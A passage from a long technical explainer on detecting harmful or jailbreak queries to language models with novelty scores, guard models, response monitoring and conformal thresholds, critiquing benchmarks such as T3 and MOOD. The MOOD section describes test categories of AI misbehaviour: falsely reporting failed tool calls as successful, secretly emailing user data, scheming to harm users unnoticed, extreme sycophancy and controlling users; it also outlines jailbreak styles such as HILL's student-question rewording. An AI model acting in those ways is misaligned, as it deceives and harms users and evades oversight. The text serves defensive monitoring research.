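A novelty detector also makes the opposite mistake of flagging harmless queries because they are new. JailDAM (Nian et al., 2025), a jailbreak detector for vision-language models, shows how serious this can be. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it. The network trains only on harmless inputs, so it should rebuild those well and attacks badly. The novelty score is the error in the rebuilt input.

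*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* describes two tests of this design. In both, the autoencoder was trained on 80% of MM-Vet, a set of harmless questions about images. The first test evaluated it on the other 20% and a set of harmful requests. The second used the same trained network but added harmless inputs from two new sources: questions about medical images and text-only instructions from Alpaca.

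| Harmless inputs in the test | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet only | 0.913 | 0.949 | 0.976 |
| MM-Vet, medical images and text-only instructions | 0.706 | 0.569 | 0.945 |

The medical questions caused most of the drop in performance. Their average reconstruction error was 0.166, compared with 0.099 for the familiar harmless questions and 0.158 for the harmful requests. Harmless medical questions therefore looked slightly more abnormal, on average, than harmful requests. Precision fell partly because there were more harmless inputs, so the fall in AUROC is better evidence that the detector confuses unfamiliar questions with harmful ones.

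In conference slides on T3, Sankar, Gupta and colleagues explain that detectors of this kind rely on the premise that safe prompts occupy a concentrated region of the embedding space and harmful ones tend to fall outside it. Even if every harmful prompt fell outside that region, most of the prompts there could still be harmless at a service where misuse is rare.

An operator can reduce these false alarms by comparing each query with a second distribution or by adding harmless examples to the reference set. A guard model run alongside the detector can assess whether a query is harmful, which a novelty score does not measure.

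### Comparing two distributions

Bayes' rule shows what a novelty score leaves out. For a query x,

P(harmful | x) / P(harmless | x) = [p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless)] × [P(harmful) / P(harmless)]

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, and the second is how common harmful queries are overall. A detector with only normal examples can estimate only the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The Swahili question about glasses has a low density among the insurer's normal queries, but probably among harmful queries too, so the ratio could be unremarkable.

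By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, flagging the queries with the highest likelihood ratios (density among harmful queries divided by density among harmless ones) gives the highest possible recall for a given false positive rate. The operator must know both densities to do this, and the density of harmful queries changes whenever someone invents a new kind of misuse.

The second distribution doesn't have to consist of harmful queries. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a broad background collection:

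RMD(x) = D²(x) − D₀²(x)

D is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest group of normal examples, and D₀ is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to the background. In the original method, the background was all the groups combined. Variation common to both distances cancels out.

Suppose embeddings have 1,024 coordinates and the two Gaussians agree in 1,000 directions. In the other 24, the background has twice the standard deviation. An unusual query that adds 40 to D² in those 24 directions is hard to notice, because D² has a standard deviation of 45 among normal queries, which puts the query only 0.9 standard deviations above the average. In the relative distance, the 1,000 shared directions cancel. The query is then 30 above the average, and the standard deviation among normal queries is only 5.2, so the query is 5.8 standard deviations above the average.

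Language models allow a similar comparison. The operator takes a base model and a copy fine-tuned on normal queries, then scores a text by how much better the base model predicts it:

s(x) = (log p_base(x) − log p_tuned(x)) / T

where T is the number of tokens. A rare surname surprises both models about equally, so it hardly affects the score. In an invented example, an insurance question has an average loss per token of 2.5 under the base model and 2.0 under the tuned one, while a request for Python code has losses of 1.5 and 1.8. The tuned model's perplexity is 7.4 for the insurance question and 6.0 for the code, so perplexity alone makes the code look more normal. The comparison gives −0.5 for the insurance question and +0.3 for the code, which is the right order.

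Neither method separates unfamiliar queries from harmful ones, because a background of general text is mostly harmless. They measure whether a query is more typical of general text than of the insurer's traffic, which is closer to testing whether the query is in scope. They can also make the Swahili problem worse. If the background contains a lot of Swahili and the reference set contains none, the Swahili question is close to the background and far from the reference set, so it gets a high score.

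### Distances to harmless and harmful examples

To detect harm, the second distribution has to contain harmful examples. Representational Contrastive Scoring, or RCS, measures a query's distance to a harmless set and to a harmful set and subtracts one from the other. Its nearest-neighbour version uses

s(x) = r_k(x, harmless set) − r_k(x, harmful set)

with k = 50. Its Mahalanobis version fits a separate Gaussian to each dataset and subtracts the distance to the nearest harmful Gaussian from the distance to the nearest harmless one. Some invented distances for the insurer show what changes:

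| Query | Distance to normal set | Distance to harmful set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about glasses, in English | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.50 |
| Question about glasses, in Swahili | 1.00 | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| Fraud request of a known kind | 0.45 | 0.35 | +0.10 |
| Fraud request of a new kind | 0.45 | 0.80 | −0.35 |

With a threshold of 0.7 on the distance to the normal set, the detector flags only the Swahili question. With a threshold of 0 on the difference, it flags only the known kind of fraud. It misses the new kind of fraud in both cases.

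The harmful set can also introduce errors. If the insurer collected attacks in Swahili but had no normal Swahili queries, the Swahili question about glasses might lie 0.6 from the harmful set. Its difference would then be +0.4, the highest in the table. The two sets therefore need to cover the same languages and topics.

The RCS paper argues that its scores approximate the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For nearest neighbours, that logarithm depends on the ratio of the two distances, while RCS uses their difference. The ratio and the difference can rank queries differently, although the paper treats them as interchangeable because the logarithm is an increasing function. For example, distances of 1.0 and 0.8 have a larger difference than 0.40 and 0.25 but a smaller ratio. The scores are reasonable approximations, but the lemma's guarantee doesn't apply to them.

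RCS also changes the embeddings before measuring distances. A small network reduces the 4,096 numbers from one hidden layer to 256, and its training pulls examples from the same dataset together while pushing the harmless and harmful averages apart. The training data were 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful examples. The test mostly used other datasets and included a family of attacks that the training data lacked. These are the results with LLaVA, along with two versions of JailDAM:

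| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 70.6% | 27.1% | 0.789 |
| JailDAM with a second autoencoder for harmful inputs | 93.4% | 24.4% | 0.915 |
| RCS, nearest neighbours | 94.1% | 10.1% | 0.977 |
| RCS, Mahalanobis | 97.2% | 15.2% | 0.986 |

Comparing the two JailDAM rows is the fairest test of adding a second distribution, because both use the same encoder and autoencoder design. At the chosen thresholds, recall rose by 23 percentage points, but the false positive rate fell by less than three. RCS had fewer false positives, but it also used LLaVA's hidden layers, which JailDAM does not.

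A false positive rate of 10% is still far too high for most services. If 100 of a service's 100,000 queries were harmful, the nearest-neighbour version would flag about 94 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. With Qwen2.5-VL, the false positive rates were 18% to 25%. They also varied between training runs, which the paper attributes to training the small network on only 2,000 examples.

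The paper points out that an operator could choose a stricter threshold and that a high AUROC suggests recall would remain high, but it doesn't report recall at a false positive rate of 1%. If harmful and harmless scores followed bell curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.986 would correspond to a recall of about 78% at that rate. This would still be a good result, but nearly a quarter of the harmful queries would go undetected.

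The most informative test used SafeMTData, a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks that begin with innocent-looking requests and gradually become harmful. RCS was 11.2% accurate on these conversations when its training data included none of them. The attacks are designed to look harmless, and they didn't resemble the known attacks. After the team added 5 to 10 examples, performance rose sharply, and the detector remained accurate on the original datasets.

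The number is surprisingly small for a nearest-neighbour score with k = 50, since ten examples cannot supply fifty neighbours. The improvement probably came from retraining the small network, which could move the new attacks towards the other harmful examples. Adding ten rows to a stored harmful set without retraining would therefore probably not have the same effect. The paper gives a bound on the number of examples needed, but the bound contains an unknown constant, and the team chose a plausible range for it after seeing that 5 to 15 examples were enough.

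With this approach, someone has to notice a new attack and collect examples before RCS can recognise it. Novelty detection was attractive because it avoided this delay. Ten examples are much easier to collect than the thousands that guard models usually train on, so the delay may be shorter. Until the examples are collected, a harmful query that looks normal will pass, as it would with an ordinary novelty detector.

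### Reading the response as well

A response can reveal harm that is hard to see in the prompt. If the insurer's chatbot answers the fraud question with instructions for inventing an appointment, the answer is easier to recognise as harmful than the question. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) therefore analyses prompts and responses together. On three benchmarks, including OR-Bench, this improved F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, by up to 6.3 points over earlier OOD methods (from 0.871 to 0.934). F1 depends on the mix of harmful and harmless examples, so the gain in live traffic could be quite different.

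Liu and colleagues' detector, TrajGuard, monitors the response as the model generates it. They first fit one Gaussian to 8,000 harmless instructions and another to 10,000 harmful ones. For each response token and each of eight layers, TrajGuard subtracts the squared Mahalanobis distance to the harmful Gaussian from that to the harmless one. It then smooths the result over recent tokens.

At the end of the prompt, the hidden states for jailbreaks often overlapped with those for harmless instructions, but they moved towards the harmful region during the response. This happened almost immediately with Vicuna-7B and after more than 37 tokens with Llama-2-7B. By then, an operator who streams responses would already have shown the user the start of the answer.

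If the score stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row, TrajGuard pauses the response and uses a language model to check whether the text so far is harmful. If the model classifies the text as harmless, generation resumes and the score starts again from a safe value. Liu and colleagues report that TrajGuard stopped 95% of attacks on average, with a false positive rate below 1.5%. The second check matters here because the distance only selects which responses to examine, and the language model classifies them as harmful or harmless.

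Reading the response helps more with disguised harm than with false alarms on unfamiliar groups of users. It does little for the Swahili question about glasses, because the chatbot's answer will probably be in Swahili too, so the exchange will be as unfamiliar as the question.

### A guard model beside the detector

An operator can leave the novelty score as it is and combine it with a guard model's judgement. Feng and colleagues tested this combination on their MOOD benchmark, whose training data leave out seven kinds of failure:

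- Jailbreaks, such as harmful requests in code or in a fictional setting.
- Deception about missing tools, where the assistant claims that a failed or nonexistent software call worked.
- Hidden tool use, such as secretly emailing the user's data to someone.
- Insecure code in answer to an ordinary programming request.
- Scheming, where the assistant's visible reasoning contains a plan to harm the user without being noticed.
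- Extreme sycophancy, or flattery at the expense of the truth.
- Controlling behaviour, where the assistant steers the user towards harmful choices.

The first four involve prompts unlike those in training. In the other three, the prompts are ordinary and only the assistant's responses are unusual. The test sets range from 583 to 2,203 conversations.

The guard model gives each conversation a score for how unsafe it seems. Feng and colleagues combine this with the novelty score:

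S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_novelty(x)

They use the largest weight λ that doesn't reduce recall on the kind of harm the guard trained on. This gives novelty as much influence as possible without making known harm harder to detect, and it requires no examples of the seven withheld failures. The threshold allows 1% false positives on 2,160 normal safe conversations, or about 22 of them. With Gemma 2 9B, the results were as follows:

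| Failure | Guard alone | Guard and Mahalanobis | Guard, Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known kind of harm | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
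| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Jailbreaks account for over two-fifths of the total gain across the seven withheld failures. Flagging 1% of conversations at random would catch 1% of each kind of failure, so the guard alone did worse than chance on missing tools and insecure code, and the full combination still did worse than chance on both.

Feng and colleagues suggest that the failures with tools occur because software calls in the training conversations always succeeded and were labeled safe, so the guard learned to treat all such calls as safe. The novelty score must then be high enough to offset the low guard score for the total to cross the threshold.

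They also plotted the activations that the Mahalanobis distance uses, here from a guard based on Qwen2.5-32B. Normal conversations and the known kind of harm lay mainly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling responses lay along the same line, so they looked familiar, and the distance improved detection relatively little. Insecure code and the two kinds of tool deception lay further from the line, and the relative gains were larger for them, though from a base near zero.

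Two alternatives did worse. An ensemble that took the highest score from five guards had an average recall of 37.1%. Their scores were highly correlated, so the guards seldom disagreed on unfamiliar conversations. Asking an instruction-tuned model to rate each conversation against a written set of principles gave 18.2%. The model occasionally gave safe conversations very poor ratings, so the 1% limit forced the threshold to an extreme value.

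Combining all three scores raised average recall by 5 to 8 percentage points for five of the six base models, but only from 40.4% to 40.8% for Gemma 2 27B. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings didn't suit that model. With the detectors, a guard based on Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 36.7%, slightly more than a guard based on Qwen2.5-32B without them (36.0%). Novelty detection is therefore an improvement that takes little compute, at least for guards with such limited training.

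The size of the gain is also somewhat uncertain. In the paper's comparison of false positive rates, the full combination's result at 1% is 44.8% instead of 45.7%. At 0.5%, the gain over the guard alone was only 1.8 percentage points.

Another option is to train the guard on more kinds of harm. Feng and colleagues withheld each of seven failures in turn and trained a guard on the original data plus the other six. With Gemma 2 9B, average recall on the withheld failures rose from 31.3% to 51.8%, compared with 39.2% from adding both novelty detectors to the original guard. Recall on scheming reached 81.6%, but recall on insecure code was still only 1.9%.

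They conclude that variety in the training data helps with some failures but not reliably. To exclude gains that came merely from similar test sets, such as the two kinds of tool deception, they compared each of these guards with six guards that had each trained on one additional failure. They counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. This somewhat favors the six guards, because with a false positive rate of 1% each they can together flag up to 6% of normal conversations, while the single guard was limited to 1%. Even so, the single guard had the higher average recall, 51.8% against 47.0%.

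An operator who already has examples of several kinds of misuse should therefore probably train the guard on them before adding a novelty detector. The experiment doesn't show how much the detector would add to a guard trained this way.

### Adding harmless examples

Feng and colleagues measured false alarms on unfamiliar conversations using 500 harmless ones machine-translated into Swahili. They kept the threshold that allowed 1% false positives on normal conversations.

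| Monitor | Average recall | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard, Mahalanobis and perplexity | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis, with 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Perplexity flagged far fewer harmless Swahili conversations than Mahalanobis distance did, probably because the base model's pretraining data included Swahili. Using Mahalanobis distance instead of perplexity raised average recall by 1.7 percentage points, but it also raised the share of harmless Swahili conversations that were flagged by 87.5 percentage points.

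Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Gaussian reduced these false alarms from 492 of the 500 to 38, with no change in average recall. The remaining rate is still more than seven times the 1% allowed for normal conversations, but this is a large improvement for so little work.

The drop in the flag rate is also much larger than the ideal Gaussian would predict. By the earlier n/m limit, the 20 examples reduce the squared distance of the Swahili centre to about 4,300 or less. Variation within an individual conversation adds about 3,584, the number of coordinates in Gemma 2 9B's hidden layers. A typical Swahili conversation could therefore still have a squared distance of about 7,800, or a distance of 88. In the ideal Gaussian, 99% of normal conversations lie within a distance of 62, so the detector would still flag nearly every Swahili one. Reducing the flag rate to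 7.6% could take about 1,100 examples.

Real distances typically range from 50 to 100, while nearly all distances in the ideal case lie between 58 and 62. If the threshold in the experiment corresponded to a distance near 100, a conversation at 88 would pass. The guard's score may also have helped it pass. The threshold applies to the combined score, so a conversation that the guard rates as very safe can lie further out before the monitor flags it.

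The algebra also suggests why recall didn't change. The added variance lies mainly along the line from the English conversations to the Swahili ones. The harmful test conversations were in English and presumably departed from the mean in other directions. A harmful conversation in Swahili would get almost the same reduction as a harmless one.

The benchmark contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so its unchanged recall doesn't measure whether the monitor catches them. The guard's rate of 0% is hard to interpret for the same reason. The guard may be correctly classifying the Swahili conversations as safe, or it may never flag anything in Swahili. If it never does, the 20 examples have removed the only part of the monitor that would have reacted to a harmful request in that language.

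Swahili may also be an unusually easy group to add. All 500 conversations are machine translations of the same kind of exchange, so they probably differ from the normal ones in much the same way. Queries with pasted legal letters, hospital bills and half-finished forms differ from the normal ones in many ways, and 20 examples might cover only a few of them. The experiment also doesn't show what happens after an operator adds 50 languages and 50 new topics. Each addition widens the Gaussian in another direction, and eventually it may widen in a direction that separates harmful queries from normal ones.

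The insurer can still use this remedy for its own Swahili customers, as long as someone who reads Swahili checks the 20 examples. It should also test both the guard and the updated detector on some harmful questions in Swahili, written by staff if necessary. If the guard misses them, the insurer needs a better guard for Swahili before it treats the language as normal.

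## Testing a reference set before it is used

Before relying on a reference set, an operator should test the detector on harmless and harmful queries that are not in the set. A badly designed test can make the detector look much better than it is. Suppose the insurer takes its harmless test queries from its own chat log and its harmful ones from a public collection of hateful tweets. A detector that recognises harm and a detector that merely recognises tweets would do equally well. In this table of invented rates, the test covers only the top two rows:

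| Texts | Flagged by a harm detector | Flagged by a tweet detector |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless chat queries | 1% | 1% |
| Hateful tweets | 98% | 98% |
| Harmless tweets | 1% | 98% |
| Harmful chat queries | 98% | 1% |

The insurer receives chat queries, so in live use the tweet detector would miss almost all the harmful ones. This problem, called corpus confounding, can arise when the harmless and harmful examples come from different collections. The novelty score may then reflect differences in the texts' length, register or format instead of harm.

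### Recognising the dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this matters for detectors of malicious prompts. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, combined 18 public datasets and trained a simple classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so any feature that identified one of those datasets also revealed the label. The AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin excluded one dataset at a time from training and tested on it. Another classifier, trained to identify the dataset a prompt came from, was right 96.6% of the time.

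For an operator, the results on benign datasets matter most, because they show how many false alarms an unfamiliar source of harmless text can cause:

| Benign dataset left out of training | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Dolly (instructions) | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca (instructions) | 2.0% |
| SoftAge (prompt engineering) | 4.9% |
| 10k Prompts (varied prompts) | 7.6% |
| Enron (business emails) | 17.4% |

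When training included other Enron emails, the rate on new ones was only 0.8%. Without them, most of the remaining training emails contained hidden attacks, so the classifier had probably learned to treat emails as suspicious. Leaving out Dolly had little effect because the training data still included OpenOrca, a similar dataset.

Fomin also tried to remove information about the source by deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the datasets. Average accuracy fell by 1.75 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another, so some of those directions evidently also carried information about harm.

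Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) also found, in *False Sense of Security*, that classifiers trained on activations had learned instruction patterns and trigger words instead of harmful meaning. Simple methods based on short runs of words performed comparably. A novelty detector is at least as prone to this problem, because it has no harmful examples from which to learn which differences matter.

### What T3's benchmarks measure

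T3, the detector that compares prompts with safe text using three encoders, has the most extensive published tests of this kind. In most of them, Ganguly and colleagues take the harmless examples from held-out texts in the four collections that also supply the reference set (Alpaca, Dolly, OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF), and the harmful examples from separate benchmarks.

The FPR@95 figures in Ganguly and colleagues' paper need correcting before anyone uses them. The paper defines FPR@95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but the reported figures don't fit that definition. On OR-Bench, with 1,500 safe and 600 toxic test prompts, the reported value is 0.2217. No whole number of prompts out of 1,500 gives that value, but 133 out of 600 does. On a set of 46 jailbreaks and 250 safe prompts, the reported value is 0.0435, which matches 2 out of 46 but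 no whole number out of 250.

FPR@95 in this paper is therefore almost certainly the share of harmful prompts that pass when the detector flags 5% of safe ones. If so, the 22% on OR-Bench is the share of toxic prompts that T3 misses, not the share of harmless prompts it flags. The paper's claim that T3 reduces mistaken refusals by 75% then has no support, because the measure fixes the rate of mistaken refusals at about 5% for every method. The rise on OffensEval from 2% to about 40% with larger encoders likewise means more missed tweets, not more false alarms. The AUROC figures are unaffected.

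These are the results for T3's support-vector version, with FPR@95 read in this way:

| Harmful texts | AUROC | Missed at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (tweets) | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| Davidson (tweets) | 0.991 | 3.5% |
| RealToxicityPrompts (web text) | 0.968 | 16.7% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 0.968 | 17.2% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 0.862 | 45.4% |
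| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct (harmful requests) | 0.759 | 68.0% |
| XSTest (harmful requests that resemble harmless ones) | 0.580 | 87.6% |

T3's other version, which uses a Gaussian mixture, missed 81.4% on XSTest. Both versions do best on tweets, which look nothing like the instructions in the reference set, and much worse on most collections of harmful instructions. This pattern would be expected if T3 partly recognises the kind of text, but hate speech may also be easier to detect than a politely worded harmful request. Testing T3 on harmless tweets would separate the two explanations, which these tests cannot do. The test would be easy to run because OffensEval includes inoffensive tweets as well as offensive ones. If T3 flagged only 5% of the inoffensive tweets, its result on OffensEval could not be explained by its recognising tweets.

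AdvBench is an exception among the harmful requests, probably because its prompts are very similar to one another and T3's batch measures detect groups of similar queries. In a poster on T3, Ganguly and colleagues indicate that they compute these measures on a mixture of test data.

The comparison with other detectors is also too favourable to T3. Ganguly and colleagues say that the best rival has an FPR@95 of 75.2% on OffensEval and 61.7% on Davidson, but their results show Perspective API, a commercial toxicity scorer, at 51.7% and 10.7%. T3 is still clearly ahead on these tweets, but its FPR@95 on Davidson is lower by a factor of about 3, not 18. On CivilComments, Perspective API missed slightly fewer harmful comments than T3 (14.1% against 17.2%).

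### When AUROC falls below 0.5

Several older methods in the same tests had an AUROC far below 0.5. ViM, which measures variation in directions where the reference set hardly varies, scored 0.144 on MaliciousInstruct. It rated the harmful instruction as more typical than the held-out safe text in 86% of pairs, so it separated the two groups fairly well but in the wrong order.

A programming error that reversed the score would have the same effect, but on every benchmark. ViM scored 0.66 on RealToxicityPrompts, so a simple reversal can't explain its results. A reversal remains possible for ReAct, which scored below 0.5 on 11 of the 12 main benchmarks for toxicity and harmful requests. ReAct was designed for image classifiers, and Ganguly and colleagues had to train a substitute classifier to use it on text.

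For ViM and the distance-based methods, the reversal more likely occurs because the safe texts are so mixed that a short harmful request looks typical of them, as already suggested for Mahalanobis distance. An operator who gets such a result should check which safe texts score highest. If they are mostly long, repeating the test with harmless and harmful texts of equal length will show how much of the reversal comes from length.

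Reversing the score would not help. ViM's AUROC would rise to 0.86 on MaliciousInstruct but fall to 0.34 on RealToxicityPrompts, and an operator doesn't know which kind of misuse will come next.

### Changing the reference set for a test

Ganguly and colleagues say that T3 works in more than 14 languages after learning only from safe English text. But the reference set for that test was 30,000 prompts from OpenAssistant's second dataset, and the appendix mentions no language filter. Zhao and colleagues counted 11 languages in the OpenAssistant data they compared with WildChat. The reference set was therefore probably multilingual, unless Ganguly and colleagues removed the other languages without reporting it.

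Even with a purely English reference set, the test wouldn't prove the claim, because it has no harmless texts from the same sources as the harmful ones. A detector that flagged every foreign-language text would do very well on the non-English parts. On one of the two multilingual benchmarks, T3's AUROC was 0.980 in English and between 0.977 and 0.982 in the other 13 languages, so it probably wasn't reacting to language, but it could still have been detecting the benchmark's style. A convincing test would use harmless and harmful texts from the same source in each language.

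The OR-Bench test comes closer to this, because the harmless and toxic prompts are parts of one benchmark. T3's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93, and at 5% false positives it caught 75% to 78% of the toxic prompts. This is the best evidence in the paper that T3 can detect more than a change of source. But the reference set for this test was OR-Bench's own harmless prompts, so the result doesn't show how often the general reference set leads to mistaken refusals of borderline prompts. Measuring that would require scoring the same 1,500 harmless test prompts against the general set.

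WildGuardMix, which labels prompts as harmful or harmless, could have provided another same-source test. The evaluation of T3 instead used harmless examples from its usual mixture. It also counted every adversarial prompt as harmful, even those labelled harmless. On the human-labelled part, T3's AUROC was 0.86 to 0.89, and it missed 37% to 38% of the prompts in the harmful group. Some of the prompts it caught may have been harmless ones in an unusual style.

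The 46 jailbreaks come from HILL, a method that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions ("I am studying chemistry, explain this reaction..."). With harmless prompts from Dolly as its reference set, T3 flagged 44 of them. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that T3 resists attacks that imitate harmless questions, but it may have flagged these because of HILL's phrasing. Testing T3 on harmless questions in the same phrasing would settle this. The sample is also small, so with 2 misses out of 46, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 15%.

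### No method is best on every dataset

An operator might hope to avoid these problems by choosing whichever detector does best on public benchmarks. The ranking depends heavily on the benchmark, however. In 2021, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues compared popular detectors on 16 pairs of normal and outlier image datasets and found that none was consistently best. Ganguly and colleagues' results show the same for text. CIDER in this table is a nearest-neighbour method, and fDBD measures distance from a classifier's decision boundary:

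| AUROC | CivilComments | RealToxicityPrompts | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER | 0.739 | 0.754 | 0.258 | 0.335 |
| fDBD | 0.490 | 0.352 | 0.851 | 0.802 |
| T3, support-vector version | 0.968 | 0.968 | 0.759 | 0.580 |

An operator who tested only on toxic comments would choose CIDER over fDBD, and one who tested only on harmful instructions would choose fDBD over both CIDER and T3.

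The ranking of guard models also depends on the test set. In Fomin's tests, Llama Guard detected 97.4% of direct harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, while PromptGuard 2, another guard from Meta, detected 36.7% and 48.5%. The model that supplies the activations can matter even more. Fomin tested a classifier on InjecAgent, a collection of instructions hidden in software responses, after leaving that dataset out of training. The classifier detected 98.9% of the attacks when it used Llama-3.1-8B and none when it used Qwen-3.5-2B. A test result therefore applies to one combination of reference set, encoder and scoring formula, and an operator who changes any of them should repeat the test.

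### A better test

The insurer should start with harmless and harmful queries from the same source. Staff found 80 harmful messages in the chat log while screening the reference set. They can compare these with harmless messages from the same weeks, matched for language, subject and length. Guard models selected most of the 80, so the sample underrepresents misuse that these models miss. To fill the gap, staff can write pairs of questions such as "How do I claim for an appointment that never happened?" and "How do I claim for an appointment that I had to cancel?" If the detector scores both questions about the same in most pairs, it can't detect this kind of fraud.

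Feng and colleagues designed three of the MOOD test sets in a similar way, by pairing ordinary prompts with unusual responses. They also checked that length and complexity alone weren't enough to identify the test sets. On these three sets, Mahalanobis distance added only 4 to 11 percentage points to the guard model's recall, whereas T3 achieved near-perfect results on tweets.

The insurer can run the same check by training a simple classifier on features such as length, punctuation and language. If this classifier separates the harmless and harmful test queries with an AUROC of 0.9, a novelty detector's score of 0.9 is no evidence that it detects harm. Staff should then match the two groups more closely on these features and repeat the test.

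Next, the insurer leaves out one harmless group at a time. For example, it removes all 762 Spanish messages from the reference set, keeps the threshold unchanged, and measures how many new harmless Spanish messages the detector flags. It then puts them back and repeats the test with Swahili, pasted letters and the other groups. Each result suggests how the detector would treat a harmless group that nobody thought to include. If the false positive rates are very high, as they were for Swahili in MOOD, the detector works only for groups the insurer already knows about.

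Test queries should also come from a later date than the reference set. Suppose a billing error in the seventh week led 400 customers to send nearly the same complaint. A random split would put some of these complaints in the reference set and others in the test set, where they would look familiar and make the false positive rate seem low. The insurer's reference set covers the first eight weeks and its calibration set the ninth, so it can use the tenth for testing. Customers who write often will still appear in both periods. To find out how often the detector wrongly flags messages from new customers, the insurer can calculate a separate rate for people whose first message came in the tenth week.

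Finally, the insurer should report the false positive rate for each language and user group, because the overall rate can hide a serious problem in a small group. Swahili accounts for 0.5% of messages after cleaning, so a random test sample of 4,000 contains about 20 Swahili messages. If the detector flags 5% of harmless Swahili messages, there is a 36% chance that it will flag none of those 20. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the insurer would need to test about 300 harmless Swahili messages and see no flags. At about 125 Swahili messages a week, collecting them would take about two and a half weeks.

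If a detector scores queries in batches, each harmful test query should go into a batch of otherwise ordinary queries, unless the operator expects harmful queries to arrive together.

If the detector does badly on a group, staff can add some of that group's harmless messages to the reference set. They then need to test the change on new messages, because the detector will score the added ones as familiar.

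## Setting the threshold

A detector's scores rank queries from familiar to unfamiliar, and the operator acts on queries that score above the threshold. The quantile rule described earlier sets the threshold so that a chosen share α of normal queries score above it.

### Why the threshold needs held-out queries

If an operator applied this rule to the reference set itself to save data, the threshold would be zero with k = 1, because each reference query is its own nearest neighbour. The detector would then flag every new query except exact copies of reference queries.

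Leaving each query out of its own list of neighbours removes most of the error. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) took a threshold from the distances within a reference set of simulated radar images, aiming for 1% false positives. On 10,000 new images of the same kind, the detector flagged 1.0% to 1.7%, depending on k and the network that produced the embeddings. The new images had a slightly different viewing angle, which may explain part of the excess. The error is far larger for a Gaussian score, which gave about 60% false positives in the earlier ideal example.

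The insurer needs a separate calibration set in any case, because small groups make up a larger share of its reference set than of its traffic.

### The conformal p-value

With n calibration queries, the conformal p-value of a new query q is

p(q) = (1 + number of calibration queries that score at least as high as q) / (n + 1)

The detector flags q if p(q) ≤ α. With the insurer's 4,000 calibration messages and α = 1%, it flags any message that scores above the 40th-highest calibration score. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) defines the same quantity for scores that fall as an input becomes more unusual, so the inequality in its definition is reversed.

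The rule keeps the false positive rate at or below α, and the proof is short. Suppose q is normal, and that q and the calibration queries are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the n + 1 queries could have arrived is equally likely. Then q is as likely to have the highest score as the second-highest, or any other rank. If no scores are tied, the numerator of p(q) is exactly the rank of q from the top, so it takes each value from 1 to n + 1 with equal probability. The detector flags q when this rank is at most α(n + 1), which happens with probability

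⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ α

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Ties can only raise the p-value, because the count includes scores equal to that of q, so the bound still holds.

The "+1" makes a small difference. If an operator with 1,000 calibration queries sets the threshold at the eleventh-highest score, so that exactly ten exceed it, a new normal query scores above it with probability 11/1,001, or about 1.1%. The conformal rule uses the tenth-highest score, which gives 10/1,001, just under 1%.

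The proof makes no assumption about the encoder, the scoring formula or the shape of the distribution. It applies even to a detector that assigns random scores, which would have a recall and a false positive rate of 1%. The proof requires exchangeability, which fails if live traffic has changed since the operator collected the calibration set, or if the operator used the calibration queries to choose k or the encoder.

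The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when q scores above every calibration query. A detector can therefore flag a query at level α only if 1/(n + 1) ≤ α. A 1% level needs at least 99 calibration queries, and a 0.1% level needs at least 999. With 998, the smallest p-value is 1/999, slightly more than 0.1%, so the detector never flags anything at that level.

### The error from a single calibration set

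The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that an operator might have drawn. Any one operator has a single set, and if its highest scores happen to be low, the false positive rate will be too high for as long as the operator uses that threshold. Bates and colleagues give the exact distribution of the achieved rate, which they take from earlier work. If scores are continuous and the queries independent, it is

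achieved rate ~ Beta(l, n + 1 − l), where l = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

For n = 1,000 and α = 1%, the achieved rate follows a Beta(10, 991) distribution, with a mean of 1.0% and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. It lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases. With the insurer's 4,000 messages, the standard deviation is 0.16 points and the range is about 0.7% to 1.3%.

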